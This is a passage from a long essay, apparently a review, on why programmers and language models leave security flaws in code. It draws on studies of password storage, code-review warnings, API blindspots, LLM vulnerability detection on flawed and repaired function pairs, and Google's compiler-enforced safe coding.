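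Naiakshina's (2020) doctoral thesis on the whole series, *Don't Blame Developers!*, describes an online version with 36 professional developers at companies. They submitted significantly more secure programs than the students, and chose better settings than either the students or the freelancers. The security request still made a significant difference, and so did the framework. Serafini, Horstmann and Naiakshina (2024), in *Engaging Company Developers in Security Research Studies*, say that the corporate environment, which the lab could not reproduce, significantly influences security behaviour. Several of the students had expected this, saying that in a company a supervisor or a security expert would check for security and ask for it.

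Naiakshina, Danilova and Smith (2022) look back on the series in *Lessons Learned in Five Years of Conducting Security Studies With Software Developers*. They recommend studying students to learn what makes code more or less secure, but not to estimate how secure professional code is. That seems right, because the finding that nobody stores passwords securely without being asked comes from 20 students in Bonn, while the finding that asking increases the number who do has been repeated across students, two sets of freelancers and company developers.

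### Why security stays out of mind

The Bonn experiments show that a request changes what people write, but they don't show what people were thinking before the request. Oliveira, Rosenthal and colleagues (2014) offer a psychological explanation in *It's the Psychology Stupid*. People can hold only a few things in mind at once, so they solve most problems with heuristics, mental shortcuts that leave out much of the available information. A programmer's shortcuts cover the usual inputs and the features that the customer wants, but leave out the unusual inputs that attacks depend on. One participant said, "we do not tend to think of the user as evil".

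To test this, Oliveira and colleagues gave 47 people six short pieces of code with security flaws, including SQL injection and a buffer overflow. Most participants were developers in industry, and the others were mainly students, lecturers, managers and testers. For the first two pieces, participants described what the code did and made a small change to it, with no hint that anything was wrong. For the next two, they also had to say whether the code could produce unexpected results. For the last two, the researchers told them that the code had a security flaw and asked where it was.

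Two graders marked each answer from 0, for completely wrong, to 2, for identifying the exact flaw. The average was 0.31 without a hint, 0.90 with the question about unexpected results and 1.10 with the explicit warning. A vague question that did not mention security produced most of the improvement seen with the explicit warning. Afterwards, 39 of the 47 participants said the explicit warning had changed how they approached the code.

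Oliveira and colleagues also compared these answers with the flaws that each participant claimed to know. Twenty-five people (53%) failed to connect a flaw they knew about with the code in front of them, and 17 (36%) left a flaw they knew about in the code when they had a chance to remove it. These results illustrate the first view, although the study relied on participants to report, at the end of the session, which flaws they were familiar with.

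The code samples came in random order, but the hints always went from none to explicit. By the fifth sample, participants had practiced on four others and may have grown suspicious, so the hints may not fully explain the higher scores. The flaw that people most often failed to connect was also subtle. A login page gave one error message for an unknown username and another for a wrong password, which helps an attacker find out which usernames exist before guessing their passwords. Someone can know that attackers guess passwords without having learned that two different error messages make it easier. Seventeen of the 25 people missed this flaw, while only six missed SQL injection despite knowing about it.

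Even after an explicit warning that the code was insecure, participants scored only slightly above half marks on average. If they had merely forgotten to think about security, the warning should have raised their scores more.

Heuristics explain why the size of a task matters. In an earlier experiment that Naiakshina and colleagues describe, 307 users of the code-sharing site GitHub worked on three short tasks, including completing a function to store login details. Nobody asked them for security, yet only 17.4% stored the passwords in plain text. These volunteers had more experience than the Bonn students, so the two groups are not directly comparable. But someone writing a single function to store passwords will probably think about passwords, whereas the students spent hours connecting web pages to a database, and the password was one field among several.

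A faint hint does not always work, however. The code that the Bonn researchers sent to their first 17 freelancers mistakenly included imports of two of Java's security libraries. The researchers worried that the imports would alert the freelancers who had not been asked to store passwords securely, but none of those freelancers did so.

### What people wrote once somebody asked

The three Bonn counts above do not use the same definition of "secure". The four students out of ten in the first study had reached six points. The 12 students out of 20 and the 13 freelancers out of 21 needed only to use some kind of hash. Even MD5 applied once without a salt counted, although MD5 is an old and very fast hash that has been unfit for passwords for years.

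Naiakshina and colleagues published the details of every freelancer's program, which makes it possible to sort the first submissions more finely:

| First submission | With security request | Without security request |
|---|---|---|
| Reached six points | 5 | 2 |
| Used a hash but scored lower | 8 | 2 |
| Used Base64 or reversible encryption | 5 | 3 |
| Stored plain text | 3 | 14 |
| Total | 21 | 21 |

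Freelancers were much more likely to try to protect the passwords when they were asked to. With the request, 18 of 21 tried, compared with 7 of 21 without it. But the request did not make the attempts any better. Five of the 18 attempts with the request (28%) reached six points, as did two of the seven without it (29%). Counting only programs that reached six points, the difference between the groups is five of 21 against two of 21, which could easily be chance.

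Eight of the 43 freelancers ended up using Base64, which gives passwords no protection, and one said the result was "very tough to decrypt". Base64 is a way of writing data with 64 ordinary characters so that it can, for instance, be sent by email intact. It turns `password` into `cGFzc3dvcmQ=`, which looks secret, but anyone can turn it back without a key.

Six others used reversible encryption, which needs a key. The website must keep that key somewhere the program can reach, so a thief who breaks in may well get it along with the passwords. Almost all of these freelancers had made the key by joining the website's name to another word, so a thief might be able to guess it without stealing it. One of the six said that he had used a hashing algorithm. Many freelancers used "hashing" and "encryption" interchangeably, and those who searched for the wrong word probably found the wrong code.

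Another ten used MD5. One said they had used it many times and "not faced any security issues", but most insecure code causes no security issues until somebody attacks it.

The students also had misconceptions. One thought hashing was unnecessary because the connection to the website would be encrypted, but that encryption protects a password only on its way to the database, not once it is stored there. Others thought secure storage meant making users choose longer passwords. None of the students used Base64 or reversible encryption.

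A few freelancers knew their methods were flawed and used them anyway. One who had received the request submitted Base64 although he knew it was the wrong technique, and he mentioned a lack of time. Another kept MD5 although he knew it was outdated. Both had the relevant knowledge and had been prompted to use it, so neither ignorance nor forgetting explains their code.

The fairest test of this view came after the first submissions. Whenever a freelancer's code stored the password in plain text, the researchers replied that they had seen the password in clear text and asked, "Could you also store it securely?" Eighteen freelancers received this message. They had all taken the job already, so nobody could avoid the request by declining the job, and the message gave no hint about which method to use.

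All 18 changed their code. One freelancer, whose fee was €100, had stored passwords in plain text and sent back a version using bcrypt with good settings four minutes later. He almost certainly knew how to do this already, which makes him as clear a case of unused knowledge as any in the series. Another replied that the change was "a piece of cake" and took ten minutes to add unsalted MD5, which is too weak for storing passwords.

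Twelve of the 18 now used a hash, three used Base64 and three used reversible encryption. Eight of those 12 chose a fast hash and left out the salt. That leaves four who had omitted a sound defence but could supply one when asked, and at least two of them had copied theirs from the web.

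## Second view: the knowledge is less complete than it sounds

Someone can recite the rule "check everything a user sends" and still miss a line of code that breaks it. The freelancers who used Base64 or unsalted MD5 when asked for security had a similar problem, because they knew that passwords need protection but not what protects them. On the second view, people and models usually learn a rule as a sentence, perhaps with one well-known example, and never learn to recognise most of the places where it applies. If so, asking for secure code should work well for flaws that resemble the example and badly for the rest.

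Password storage is a poor test of this idea, because a programmer who is asked to store passwords securely also learns where the defence belongs. A better test is to hide a flaw in ordinary code, see who notices it, and then tell those who missed it only that a flaw exists.

### One rule and two flaws

Braz and colleagues ran this experiment with the vacation-management code described earlier. They recruited 146 people, 105 of whom had at least three years of professional programming experience, and gave each one of two versions to review. Eighty people received a version with the SQL injection flaw. The other 66 received a version that accepted a whole number from the user without checking its range, so a user could benefit by entering a negative number. For example, if a program subtracts the days someone requests from their balance, a request for minus five days adds five.

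Both flaws break the rule about checking input, and the same kind of check prevents both. But SQL injection is a famous attack that appears in textbooks and even in a popular web comic. The unchecked quantity has no similarly famous example, so a reviewer has to think of the attack unaided.

After the first review, the participants learned that the study was about security and answered questions about their knowledge and habits. The researchers then told them that the code contained a vulnerability, without naming its type or location, and invited anyone who had not found it to look again.

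| | SQL injection | Unchecked quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Found it in the first review | 52 (65%) | 14 (21%) |
| Found it after the warning | 13 (16%) | 7 (11%) |
| Never found it | 15 (19%) | 45 (68%) |
| Total | 80 | 66 |

(The article's text gives 18% for the 14 of 66, but the division comes to 21%.)

### What a bare warning recovers

Like a bare security request, the warning taught nobody anything about SQL or about negative numbers. The share of misses that it recovered is therefore a rough measure of inattention:

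SQL injection: 13 / 28 = 46%

unchecked quantity: 7 / 52 = 13%

Nearly half of the people who missed SQL injection needed only a nudge, compared with about one in eight of those who missed the quantity flaw. The groups are small, so the true shares could plausibly be from 30% to 64% for SQL injection and from 7% to 25% for the quantity flaw, but these ranges do not overlap.

The table also shows that the quantity flaw was harder to find, even with a warning. In the quantity group, 68% of reviewers never found the flaw, compared with 19% in the SQL group. The warning helped similar shares of all reviewers find a flaw they had first missed, 11% in the quantity group and 16% in the SQL group. The quantity reviewers were not careless, since 56% of them found an ordinary bug that Braz and colleagues had planted in both versions, compared with 49% of the SQL group.

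The participants' own explanations are harder to interpret. Among those who found SQL injection on the second look, the most common reason they gave for missing it earlier was that they needed a reminder to think about security. Some who never found it admitted ignorance, and one wrote, "I didn't know that this was a vulnerability." But people who never found the quantity flaw blamed inattention (10 mentions) or a focus on other parts of the code (9) more often than a lack of knowledge (6).

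This result supports the first view less than it appears to, because the researchers had already told the reviewers to look for a vulnerability, so a missing reminder cannot be the explanation. The reviewers also gave their reasons after reading the solution, and once somebody has pointed out a negative number, it is hard to believe that one didn't know about it. Everyone knows that numbers can be negative, but the reviewers lacked the habit of asking what a negative number would do on that line.

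The measure separates inattention from ignorance only roughly, mainly because every participant who was warned of a flaw had a real one to find. A reviewer who hears that something is wrong and sees a database query may name SQL injection because it is the most famous candidate, and might have flagged a parameterised query just as readily. A control group given clean code and the same warning would have shown how often this happens. Some people may also have found the flaw simply by reading the code twice, which a second control group could have tested by reviewing the code again without a warning.

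Other features of the experiment may have lowered the recovery rates. The 28 people who missed a textbook flaw probably knew less about it than the 52 who found it, so 46% is not an estimate for programmers in general. The second review was also optional for anyone who believed they had already found the vulnerability. People in the quantity group mentioned mistaking the ordinary bug for the vulnerability eight times, and some of them may not have looked again. Even if we leave out eight people, the recovery rate for the quantity flaw rises only to 7 of 44, or 16%.

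### Interfaces that mislead experienced programmers

Braz and colleagues found no clear effect of years of professional experience on who spotted the flaw in the first review. People who regularly thought about vulnerabilities while coding were more likely to spot it, as were people who often reviewed code. The results for experience were similar in two larger sets of puzzles.

Programmers do much of their work by calling functions from libraries that other people wrote. A library's functions and the rules for using them make up its application programming interface (API). A blindspot is a property of an API that causes security flaws by leading programmers to misjudge what the API does. For *API Blindspots*, Oliveira, Lin and colleagues (2018) wrote 24 short Java puzzles, 16 of them with a blindspot, and gave six to each of 109 developers, about two thirds of them professionals. They presented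 the study as research on how developers reason about code and did not mention security.

One puzzle concerns a method that sets the date on a server. Its central line, slightly shortened, is this:

```java
static boolean setDate(String date) throws Exception {
    return run("DATE " + date);  // run() passes this text to the Windows command line
}
```

The developers had to choose which of five options would be true if someone called the method with any text as the date. The correct option was that the method might do more than change the date. The method contains the same mistake as the bank query, in another language. If the text is `10-12-2015 && shutdown /s`, the server changes its date and then shuts down.

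The developers correctly answered 46% of the puzzles without a blindspot, but only 29% of those with one. With five options, guessing would succeed 20% of the time. In *Blindspots in Python and Java APIs Result in Vulnerable Code*, Brun, Lin and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 22 new puzzles and 129 Python developers, who solved 74% of the puzzles without a blindspot and 36% of those with one.

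Neither years of programming nor self-rated skill predicted who solved the blindspot puzzles, in Java or in Python. For Python, Brun and colleagues also ran a Bayesian analysis, which can distinguish evidence of no effect from a lack of evidence. It favoured no effect. But nearly all of the Python developers had at least two years of experience in the language, and each answered only four puzzles with a blindspot, so the results don't rule out a difference between professionals and complete beginners.

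The developers also rated the blindspot puzzles as no more difficult, unclear or unfamiliar than the others. They were free to look things up, but anyone who did so only when in doubt would often have had no reason to. One puzzle built a `PreparedStatement` from joined strings. Code like that may even reassure a reader because it contains the approved term.

These experiments fit the second view, but they can't establish it. Brun and colleagues acknowledge that their design does not show why the developers failed. Nobody asked the developers to think about security, so some may have had knowledge they didn't use. But the correct answer was one of the options on the screen, a bigger hint than most programmers get at work.

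The results are also inconsistent. In Java, a blindspot lowered scores only for functions that handle input and output, such as reading and writing files. It made no clear difference for cryptography or for functions that process text, the category that includes `setDate`. Accuracy fell most in the most complex Java code, but in Python it fell most in the simplest code. Brun and colleagues speculate that simple Python makes people careless, in which case a reminder might help after all.

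### Correct definitions, wrong applications

Examiners can usually rely on a good definition because people tend to misunderstand things in a few consistent ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, and a single question can expose the mistake. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis and three co-authors make this argument precise. Let f\* be the correct interpretation of a concept, and let F be the set of interpretations that people actually hold. A set of questions S is a keystone if

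f in F, and f = f\* on every question in S, together imply f = f\* everywhere

and no smaller set would do. A person who passes the keystone must understand the concept. The inference works for a model only if the model's possible misunderstandings also lie in F. If they don't, a model can pass the exam and still have the concept wrong.

To see whether this happens, the researchers asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they still failed 40% of the tasks that asked for a new example and 40% of those that asked them to edit one. They also misclassified a little over a quarter of the examples they had to label right or wrong, compared with half for guessing. (The published rate is 0.55, on a scale where guessing scores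 1.) In one case, GPT-4o explained an alternating rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then acknowledged that they didn't.

Some of these failures look like confusion, and others look like a consistent mistake. When the researchers showed each model its own examples in a fresh conversation, GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32% of cases. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, did so in only about 2%, yet it failed to produce a valid example as often as GPT-4o did.

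None of the 32 concepts concerned security, and all of the models are old. The researchers argue that this pattern of errors is unlike human misunderstanding, but they did not give the tasks to people for comparison. They rely on their own judgment that a person who understood the concept would not make certain errors, but many programmers would have said the same about missing a negative number.

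### Vulnerable code next to its repair

The sharpest test of whether a model can apply what it knows to code is to show it a function with a real flaw and, separately, the same function after its maintainers fixed it. A model that understands the flaw should flag only the original, while one that reacts to the general look of the code will tend to give the same answer for both.

Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, gave 68 models 1,000 such pairs in C and C++. Four of the models did as follows:

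| Model | Both right | Flagged both | Cleared both | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 25% | 53% | 18% | 4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 21% | 44% | 24% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18% | 53% | 27% | 2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11% | 82% | 5% | 2% |

These figures look worse than a coin, which would get both answers right in 25% of pairs. But a coin would also get both wrong in 25%. More generally, suppose that a model flags every function with probability p, whatever the function contains. Then

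P(both right) = P(both wrong) = p(1 − p)

and the difference between the two is zero for any p. Cichoń and Dmitruk therefore subtract one from the other to find out how much a model's answers depend on the flaw. The result was 22 points for Grok 4.3, 16 for Opus 4.8 and 9 for GPT-5.2. For 37 of the 68 models, they could not distinguish it from zero.

The strong models do seem to have some knowledge, though. Opus 4.8 gave different answers for the two versions of the code in 196 pairs, and it correctly identified the flawed version in 177 of these (90%). Qwen3 8B, a much smaller model, was right in only 65% of the pairs where its answers differed. For the other 804 pairs, Opus gave the same verdict before and after the repair, as if it could recognise the kind of code in which such flaws occur but not whether this particular code had one. *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say* (Melo, Catarino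 and colleagues, 2026) found a signal inside eight small code models that ranked the flawed version as riskier in 87–88% of pairs, so a model may hold information that its verdict does not reflect.

A model can also fail this test for reasons unrelated to understanding. A repaired function may contain another flaw, in which case a model is right to flag it. Some functions are vulnerable only because of how other code calls them, so nobody could judge them in isolation. In one Linux flaw, the kernel, the core of the operating system, used a yes/no variable where it needed a count. The function that sets the variable looks fine, and the mistake is visible only in a definition in another file. Cichoń and Dmitruk did not measure how well people do on the test's pairs of functions.

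Zibaeirad and Vieira (2026) supplied that kind of context in *Calibration Without Comprehension*. They collected 417 Linux flaws with their repairs, had two reviewers check them by hand, and included the related functions and definitions. The best detection score was still only 52.1%, where guessing gives 50%. Scores stayed near chance even when the prompt named the class of flaw to look for, which is more help than Braz and colleagues gave their human reviewers. This comparison doesn't show that people would respond better to the same hint, because kernel code is far harder to judge than a vacation form. The models were also modest, up to about the level of GPT-4.1 mini.

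Other researchers report similar results on different code. In *TREAT* (2025), several models did fairly well on single functions by recognising patterns, but much worse on pairs. In *From Lab to Reality* (2025), language models had limited success distinguishing recent flaws in Linux and Chromium (the basis of the Chrome browser) from their fixes.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A model can reach a correct verdict through faulty reasoning. In *Beyond True or False*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to judge 114 real flaws and their repairs and to state the root cause of any flaw they reported. GPT-5 then compared each stated cause with one that human experts had verified. On a sample of 400 comparisons, it agreed with human judges about 95% of the time. Of the correct verdicts, 30.3% rested on faulty reasoning.

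In their opening example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 assessed a function that called `sprintf`, which does no bounds checking, and `strncpy`, which copies at most a given number of characters. Claude correctly called the function vulnerable but blamed `sprintf`. The real flaw was the `strncpy` call, which Claude described as "good practice" but which could read past the end of the data it was copying. Claude had applied a sound textbook rule to the wrong line. A developer who followed its explanation would have fixed `sprintf` and left the vulnerability in place.

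It is less clear where the reasoning goes wrong. In *Trusting the Tool* (2026), models made almost no errors about the local structure of a program, which suggests that they read the code correctly and then misjudged it. Lu and colleagues, however, found that the two most common problems were misunderstanding the code and faulty logic. Their examples included code from several levels of calling functions, where there is more to misread. Including a flaw's definition in the prompt doesn't reliably help. In *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026), the coding agent Codex and a detection tool called IRIS reported problems that did not fit the definition they were given.

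The usual kind of training has done little to help, though training should be the remedy if the problem is incomplete knowledge. Zibaeirad and Vieira trained three models further on five standard collections of vulnerable and safe code. This changed how readily the models called code vulnerable but did not make them better at telling vulnerable code from safe code. The seven security-trained models that Cichoń and Dmitruk tested all scored close to zero on the researchers' measure. According to *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* (2026), models trained on labels alone learn the surface features of vulnerable code and raise many false alarms on repaired code. Models trained to write out their reasoning missed more real flaws instead.

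Lu and colleagues had more success when they rewarded a model for correct explanations as well as correct verdicts. Their model, with only 8 billion parameters, scored 78.9% against 76.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 when the prompt named the class of flaw. GPT-5 both drafted the reference explanations and graded the answers, which may favour a model trained on explanations in the same style. Still, the result suggests that models can learn the missing knowledge, and that a "vulnerable" label alone is a poor way to teach it.

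### The reply from familiar flaws

Someone who holds the first view can accept nearly all of this evidence but reply that it concerns unfamiliar flaws. SQL injection is a familiar one, and 65 of the 80 reviewers (81%) found it when given only a bare warning. Official alerts repeatedly cover familiar flaws like this, and for these a reminder may be most of what a programmer needs.

The same reply applies to models. The pairs come largely from established C projects, where the original programmers had overlooked the flaws themselves. A model that fails on them may still easily recognise the flaw in a database query built by joining strings. Melo and colleagues point out that language models have found previously unknown vulnerabilities in real systems, which suggests they know more than the names of flaws.

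The earlier CoV-Eval results, which are only roughly comparable, come from short programs with mostly well-known flaws. GPT-4 Turbo flagged its own flawed programs there at a rate about 55 points higher than its secure ones. On real C functions, the difference is only 16 points for Opus 4.8, a much newer model. Part of the contrast comes from the design of the tests, since CoV-Eval's flawed and secure programs differ by more than a single repair, and its judge model made mistakes. But such a large gap in favour of the older model suggests that familiarity with a flaw matters a great deal.

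However, the freelancers' passwords showed that familiarity with a flaw does not guarantee a correct defence. It is also hard to tell in advance which flaws count as familiar. One of the Java puzzles from 2018 concerned log injection, which current models still write almost every time. Log injection breaks the same rule about checking input as SQL injection, but it is less famous. If models also miss log injection when they review code, the second view explains their behaviour well. If they detect it easily, they have the knowledge, and something else prevents them from applying it when they write code. Santos de Moura and his co-authors measured how often models write the flaw but did not test whether the models could find it in review.

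## Third view: defaults, deadlines and output formats decide

The third view is that people and models write whatever their tools make easiest and their work rewards, so the remedy is to change the tools and the work. For example, if every logging library removed line breaks automatically, log injection would disappear from most programs, even if the programmers had never heard of it. Christoph Kern, a security engineer at Google, makes this case most directly in *Safe Coding* (2025). He argues that neither educating developers nor hunting for bugs afterwards has reduced common flaws to an acceptable level, because programming tools make it too easy for well-intentioned people to write them. He concludes that responsibility for preventing these flaws should move from individual developers to languages, libraries and frameworks.

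One of Kern's examples shows a tool undoing the work of a programmer who knows the rule. The programmer wants to read an element of an array in C at position `base + off`, and checks the numbers first:

```c
if (base < 0 || off < 0) return -1;
int idx = base + off;
if (idx < 0) return -2;     // the compiler may delete this line
if (idx >= LEN) return -3;
return a[idx];
```

The check for a negative `idx` guards against overflow. If the two numbers add up to more than an `int` can hold, the result usually wraps round to a negative number, which is outside the array's bounds. The C standard allows a program to do anything after such an overflow, so a compiler may assume that it never happens. Two non-negative numbers then cannot have a negative sum, which makes the check redundant. GCC, a widely used compiler, removes it when optimising, so the finished program lacks the protection the programmer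 wrote.

### From manual to always-on defences

Usually the tool just doesn't help. *Exploring the Relationship Between Web Application Development Tools and Security* (Finifter and Wagner, 2011) sorts the defences in web frameworks by how much they leave to the programmer. A manual defence is a function that the programmer must call every time, like `snprintf`. An opt-in defence covers the whole application once somebody switches it on. An opt-out defence, or secure default, works unless somebody switches it off, and an always-on defence stays in place as long as the programmer uses the framework.

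Manual defences demand a consistency that people rarely have. Suppose a programmer remembers to use a parameterised query 99% of the time, and a program contains 100 queries. If the lapses are independent, the chance of getting all of them right is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

If a program gives its author 100 chances to forget a security rule, it will have at least one flaw nearly two times in three, even though the author knows the rule and almost always follows it. An opt-in defence reduces those 100 chances to one. But somebody still has to know the defence exists and remember to turn it on, which is why Spring's password encoder did not help the Bonn students who were not asked for security.

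Finifter and Wagner looked for flaws in nine versions of the same small community website. Teams of three professional programmers had each built one in 30 hours for a contest, and nobody had mentioned security to them. A review by hand and an automated attack tool together found 91 vulnerabilities. For 37 of these, the team's framework offered a manual defence that would have prevented the flaw. In 30 cases, the team had used that defence correctly elsewhere in the program.

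Incomplete knowledge doesn't easily explain those 30 cases, because the teams knew how to use the defence and sometimes did. Someone who holds the first view can call these cases lapses of attention, but it isn't obvious that a reminder at the start of the job would help people who already follow the rule in most places.

Seven of the nine teams also stored passwords insecurely. According to the study's table, four of those seven had an opt-in defence in their framework and didn't use it. (Elsewhere the study says that no PHP framework had such a defence, which would reduce the four to two.) Yet all three teams that had an opt-in defence for sessions had secure sessions. A likely reason is that the teams needed the session component to keep visitors logged in, whereas a site works even if it stores passwords in plain text.

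Nine teams are too few to settle much, especially since they chose their own languages and frameworks. The clearest pattern is that the only two teams without framework support for sessions were also the only two with insecure sessions. If support made no difference, this match would occur by chance once in 36 times.

### Making the unsafe call unavailable

Google has gone furthest in taking the choice away from programmers, and it has published results for cross-site scripting (XSS). This flaw resembles SQL injection, with a web page in place of the database command. A search page might display the visitor's search term in either of these ways:

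```js
box.innerHTML = term;     // vulnerable: the browser reads the term as part of the page's code
box.textContent = term;   // defended: the browser shows it as plain text
```

An attacker can hide code in a link to the search page and trick someone into clicking it. If the page uses the first line, the code runs with that person's access to the site and can, for example, send their private data to the attacker.

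At Google, the first line does not compile. *If It's Not Secure, It Should Not Compile*, by Wang, Bangert and Kern, describes how the company changed its compilers to reject calls that can lead to XSS. Programmers use replacements that accept only values of special types, and only a few functions with the necessary checks can produce those values. Anyone who needs the unsafe call must ask a security expert for an exemption. The query functions for Google's main databases likewise no longer accept ordinary text, only a type called `TrustedSqlString`, so a programmer who joined a visitor's name into the bank query would get an error message instead of a vulnerable program.

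Google reports that hundreds of complex web applications built on its hardened frameworks have together averaged less than one XSS report a year over three years. It also reports no SQL injection for a decade in the hundreds of applications that use the protected databases. In its core products, where it had to add the defences to existing code, XSS vulnerabilities fell by 90% in ten years.

Wang and colleagues describe a heavily developed product that had ten reported XSS flaws of the relevant kind in the year before its team adopted the new rules, two in the year of the change and one in the year after. If the underlying rate had stayed the same, ten or more of the eleven flaws from the first and last years would fall in the first year by chance about once in 170 times. But this team adopted the rules early and followed them strictly, and there was no similar team still working the old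 way for comparison.

All these figures come from Google's own staff, and none from a controlled experiment, which Wang and colleagues considered too difficult at that scale. For the company as a whole, they counted flaws that outside researchers reported for a reward, so flaws that nobody found are missing. The best evidence that the compiler checks helped is that, after they arrived, a growing proportion of the reported XSS flaws came from old code that didn't use the safe replacements, even though the amount of exempted code was shrinking. A general improvement in security would not have caused that shift so clearly.

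The effort was modest, at least for Google. The pioneer team, with a few dozen engineers working on the relevant code, took about a year to clean up its product. During five months of the company-wide launch, the security experts received fewer than eight exemption requests a week on average, while programmers were submitting roughly 10,000 changes a week that involved JavaScript. But Google keeps most of its code in one place, compiles it with one set of tools and requires review. A company without these arrangements would have to do more work to get the same protection. Programmers can also bypass the checks on purpose. Wang and colleagues show a two-line way to do this, and they rely on reviewers to catch it.

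This approach suits flaws that arise from a particular dangerous call. It does much less for access control, because no framework can know which visitors ought to see which records, and Finifter and Wagner found no automatic defence against mistakes of that kind. Passwords are awkward for a different reason. Naiakshina and colleagues looked for a framework with opt-out password storage and found none, probably because it is very hard to stop a programmer from storing an arbitrary piece of text. (Finifter and Wagner do list one, in Perl, and the team that used it was one of the two that stored passwords securely.)

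Google's results show that, for XSS flaws, a company can get nearly all the benefit without finding out why its engineers write them. We can't tell from these results whether Google's engineers used to write such flaws because they forgot the rule or because they half understood it.

### What a deadline does

Developers often blame insecure code on deadlines, but there is much less evidence for this than for the effect of defaults. There seems to be no published experiment in which programmers wrote security-sensitive code under different deadlines. The available evidence comes from experiments on software quality in general and surveys in which developers explain their own behaviour.

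*Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (2019) reviews 102 papers. Most of the high-quality studies found that people under time pressure got more done but did lower-quality work. How much people knew affected how they coped. Security probably suffers too, because people in a hurry presumably cut work that won't be missed when somebody tries out the program, including defences against attack.

Basten, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of time pressure on software quality*, tested a less obvious idea. Two developers work for the same manager, and each has a probability p of getting a deadline that they cannot meet with good work. A developer in this position can admit to the delay or take a shortcut that the manager won't notice. Admitting it costs C in reputation, but only if the colleague appears to be on time. A shortcut costs Q, because bad software damages the company's name and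 everyone in it suffers. If the colleague can be trusted to admit delays, honesty is the better choice when

(1 − p) × C ≤ Q, which means p ≥ 1 − Q/C

In the experiments Q was 2 and C was 4, so the threshold was 0.5. Below it, a developer who cares only about these penalties takes the shortcut at every impossible deadline. Above it, both do best by being honest, because lateness is so common that there is little shame in it.

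In the first experiment, 48 students played 48 rounds for money, with p set between 0.4 and 0.9. In the second, students solved real programming tasks. Shortcuts became rarer once impossible deadlines were very common, but the change came at a higher probability than the theory predicts. Basten and colleagues conclude that time pressure can help quality in this setting, which counts against simply allowing more time as a remedy.

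A missing defence resembles their shortcut because it saves work and the manager can't see it. But the model describes people who know what they are leaving out, such as the freelancer who knew Base64 was wrong but submitted it for lack of time. It doesn't fit a student who never thought about the passwords.

Survey results are mixed on how short of time developers feel. In *Is Secure Coding Education in the Industry Needed?* (Espinha Gasiba, Lechner and colleagues, 2021), 194 developers in industry rated their agreement with a series of statements. Among those about their ability to comply with secure coding rules, they agreed least with "you have the necessary time". The average was still close to neutral, though it was only 2.7 out of 5 among people with less than three years of experience. The developers also firmly rejected the idea that ignoring the rules to deliver faster is acceptable.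 Asked why they didn't use secure coding guidelines, 12 answered that security wasn't a requirement, nine that the focus was on products, and two that it took too much time. In the pilot for the same survey, reported in *Awareness of Secure Coding Guidelines in the Industry* (Espinha Gasiba, Lechner and colleagues, 2021), 57.4% of 59 developers thought they had enough time.

Developers' explanations for vulnerable code depend on what they are asked. Security Magazine reports that in a survey of 1,200 developers, 24% named time constraints as a barrier to writing secure code earlier, and 67% had shipped code with known vulnerabilities. TechRepublic's *Developers do not view application security as a top priority, study finds* reports that 36% blame the priority given to deadlines for the vulnerabilities in their code, and 33% don't know what makes it vulnerable. Xie and colleagues interviewed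 15 senior developers in 2011 and, in Espinha Gasiba's summary, instead found a disconnect between the security concepts they knew and the work they did.

All of this evidence is self-reported, and the freelancers in the Bonn study were poor judges of their own habits. Working times are more informative. The student who left the passwords in plain text with most of the day to spare can't have lacked time, and one freelancer needed only four minutes to switch to bcrypt. Developers who already know the defence can write it very quickly, while those who don't must first search for it, read about it and choose between conflicting examples. If deadlines do make code less secure, they probably do most of their harm to developers who don't know the defence, which would make time pressure partly a problem of knowledge.

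Rewards have some experimental support. In *Security Incentivization* (2026), computer science students built networked Android games, and those who could earn bonus grade points for security wrote more secure code. The Bonn freelancers did not clearly do better when paid more, but their higher fee was for the whole job, not specifically for security. The students were beginners without security training, so professionals may respond differently.

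AI assistants may delay the effect of deadlines on security until programmers review the finished code. In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional engineers about security and then watched them program with Google's Gemini. None of the engineers mentioned security in the first prompt, including those who had just explained the relevant vulnerabilities in the interview. They left it for the final review, when they were under pressure to move on. Bappy and colleagues blame the design of the tools more than ignorance or carelessness, because the assistants treat programming as a request for a function that works. The study shows that a model is likely to receive requests that don't mention security, but with 15 people and no group working without AI, it can't show that the assistants caused the engineers to put security off.

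### The model's equivalent of a deadline

For a model, the closest equivalent to a deadline is a limit on the length of its answer. A model that must finish within a few hundred tokens has less room for input checks and for reasoning about them. But many defences, including the parameterised query and `snprintf`, add almost no length. A token limit cannot explain why a model leaves these out, just as a deadline cannot explain why a programmer joins strings to build a query instead of using a placeholder. A token limit might explain why longer defences are missing, such as generating a salt or checking the return value of `snprintf`.

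Unlike a token limit, a format constraint can rule out a defence. If a template requires the stored password to be a string of exactly 64 characters, a SHA-256 hash in hexadecimal fits, but bcrypt's standard output, which has 60 characters, doesn't. A programmer given the same template couldn't use that output either, however much time they had. Most format constraints leave the defence possible, though. An instruction to answer with code only doesn't prevent anyone from writing `?`. For these constraints, Sandoval's explanation requires that the format instructions reduce how much the model's knowledge of security influences the next token. This would resemble a person concentrating so hard on filling in a form correctly that they forget what it is for. The hypothesis is reasonable, but the code-only tests described earlier can't confirm it.

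Training rewards are like a company's criteria for pay and promotion. In reinforcement learning, developers score a model's answers and adjust its parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. If the score for code depends only on whether it passes tests with ordinary inputs, both versions of the bank query pass, and training doesn't favor the safe one. A strict input check might even lower the score if it rejects an unusual input that a test requires the program to accept. None of the benchmark studies described so far varied the reward, so they cannot show how much it contributes to the problem.

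Rewards in training also have a longer effect than deadlines. A programmer's work can change within days of a manager extending a deadline, but a model's parameters still reflect what its trainers rewarded months earlier, even if a user drops every format demand. Pressure at work and knowledge are fairly easy to tell apart in a person. They are harder to separate in a model because past rewards and past lessons end up in the same parameters.

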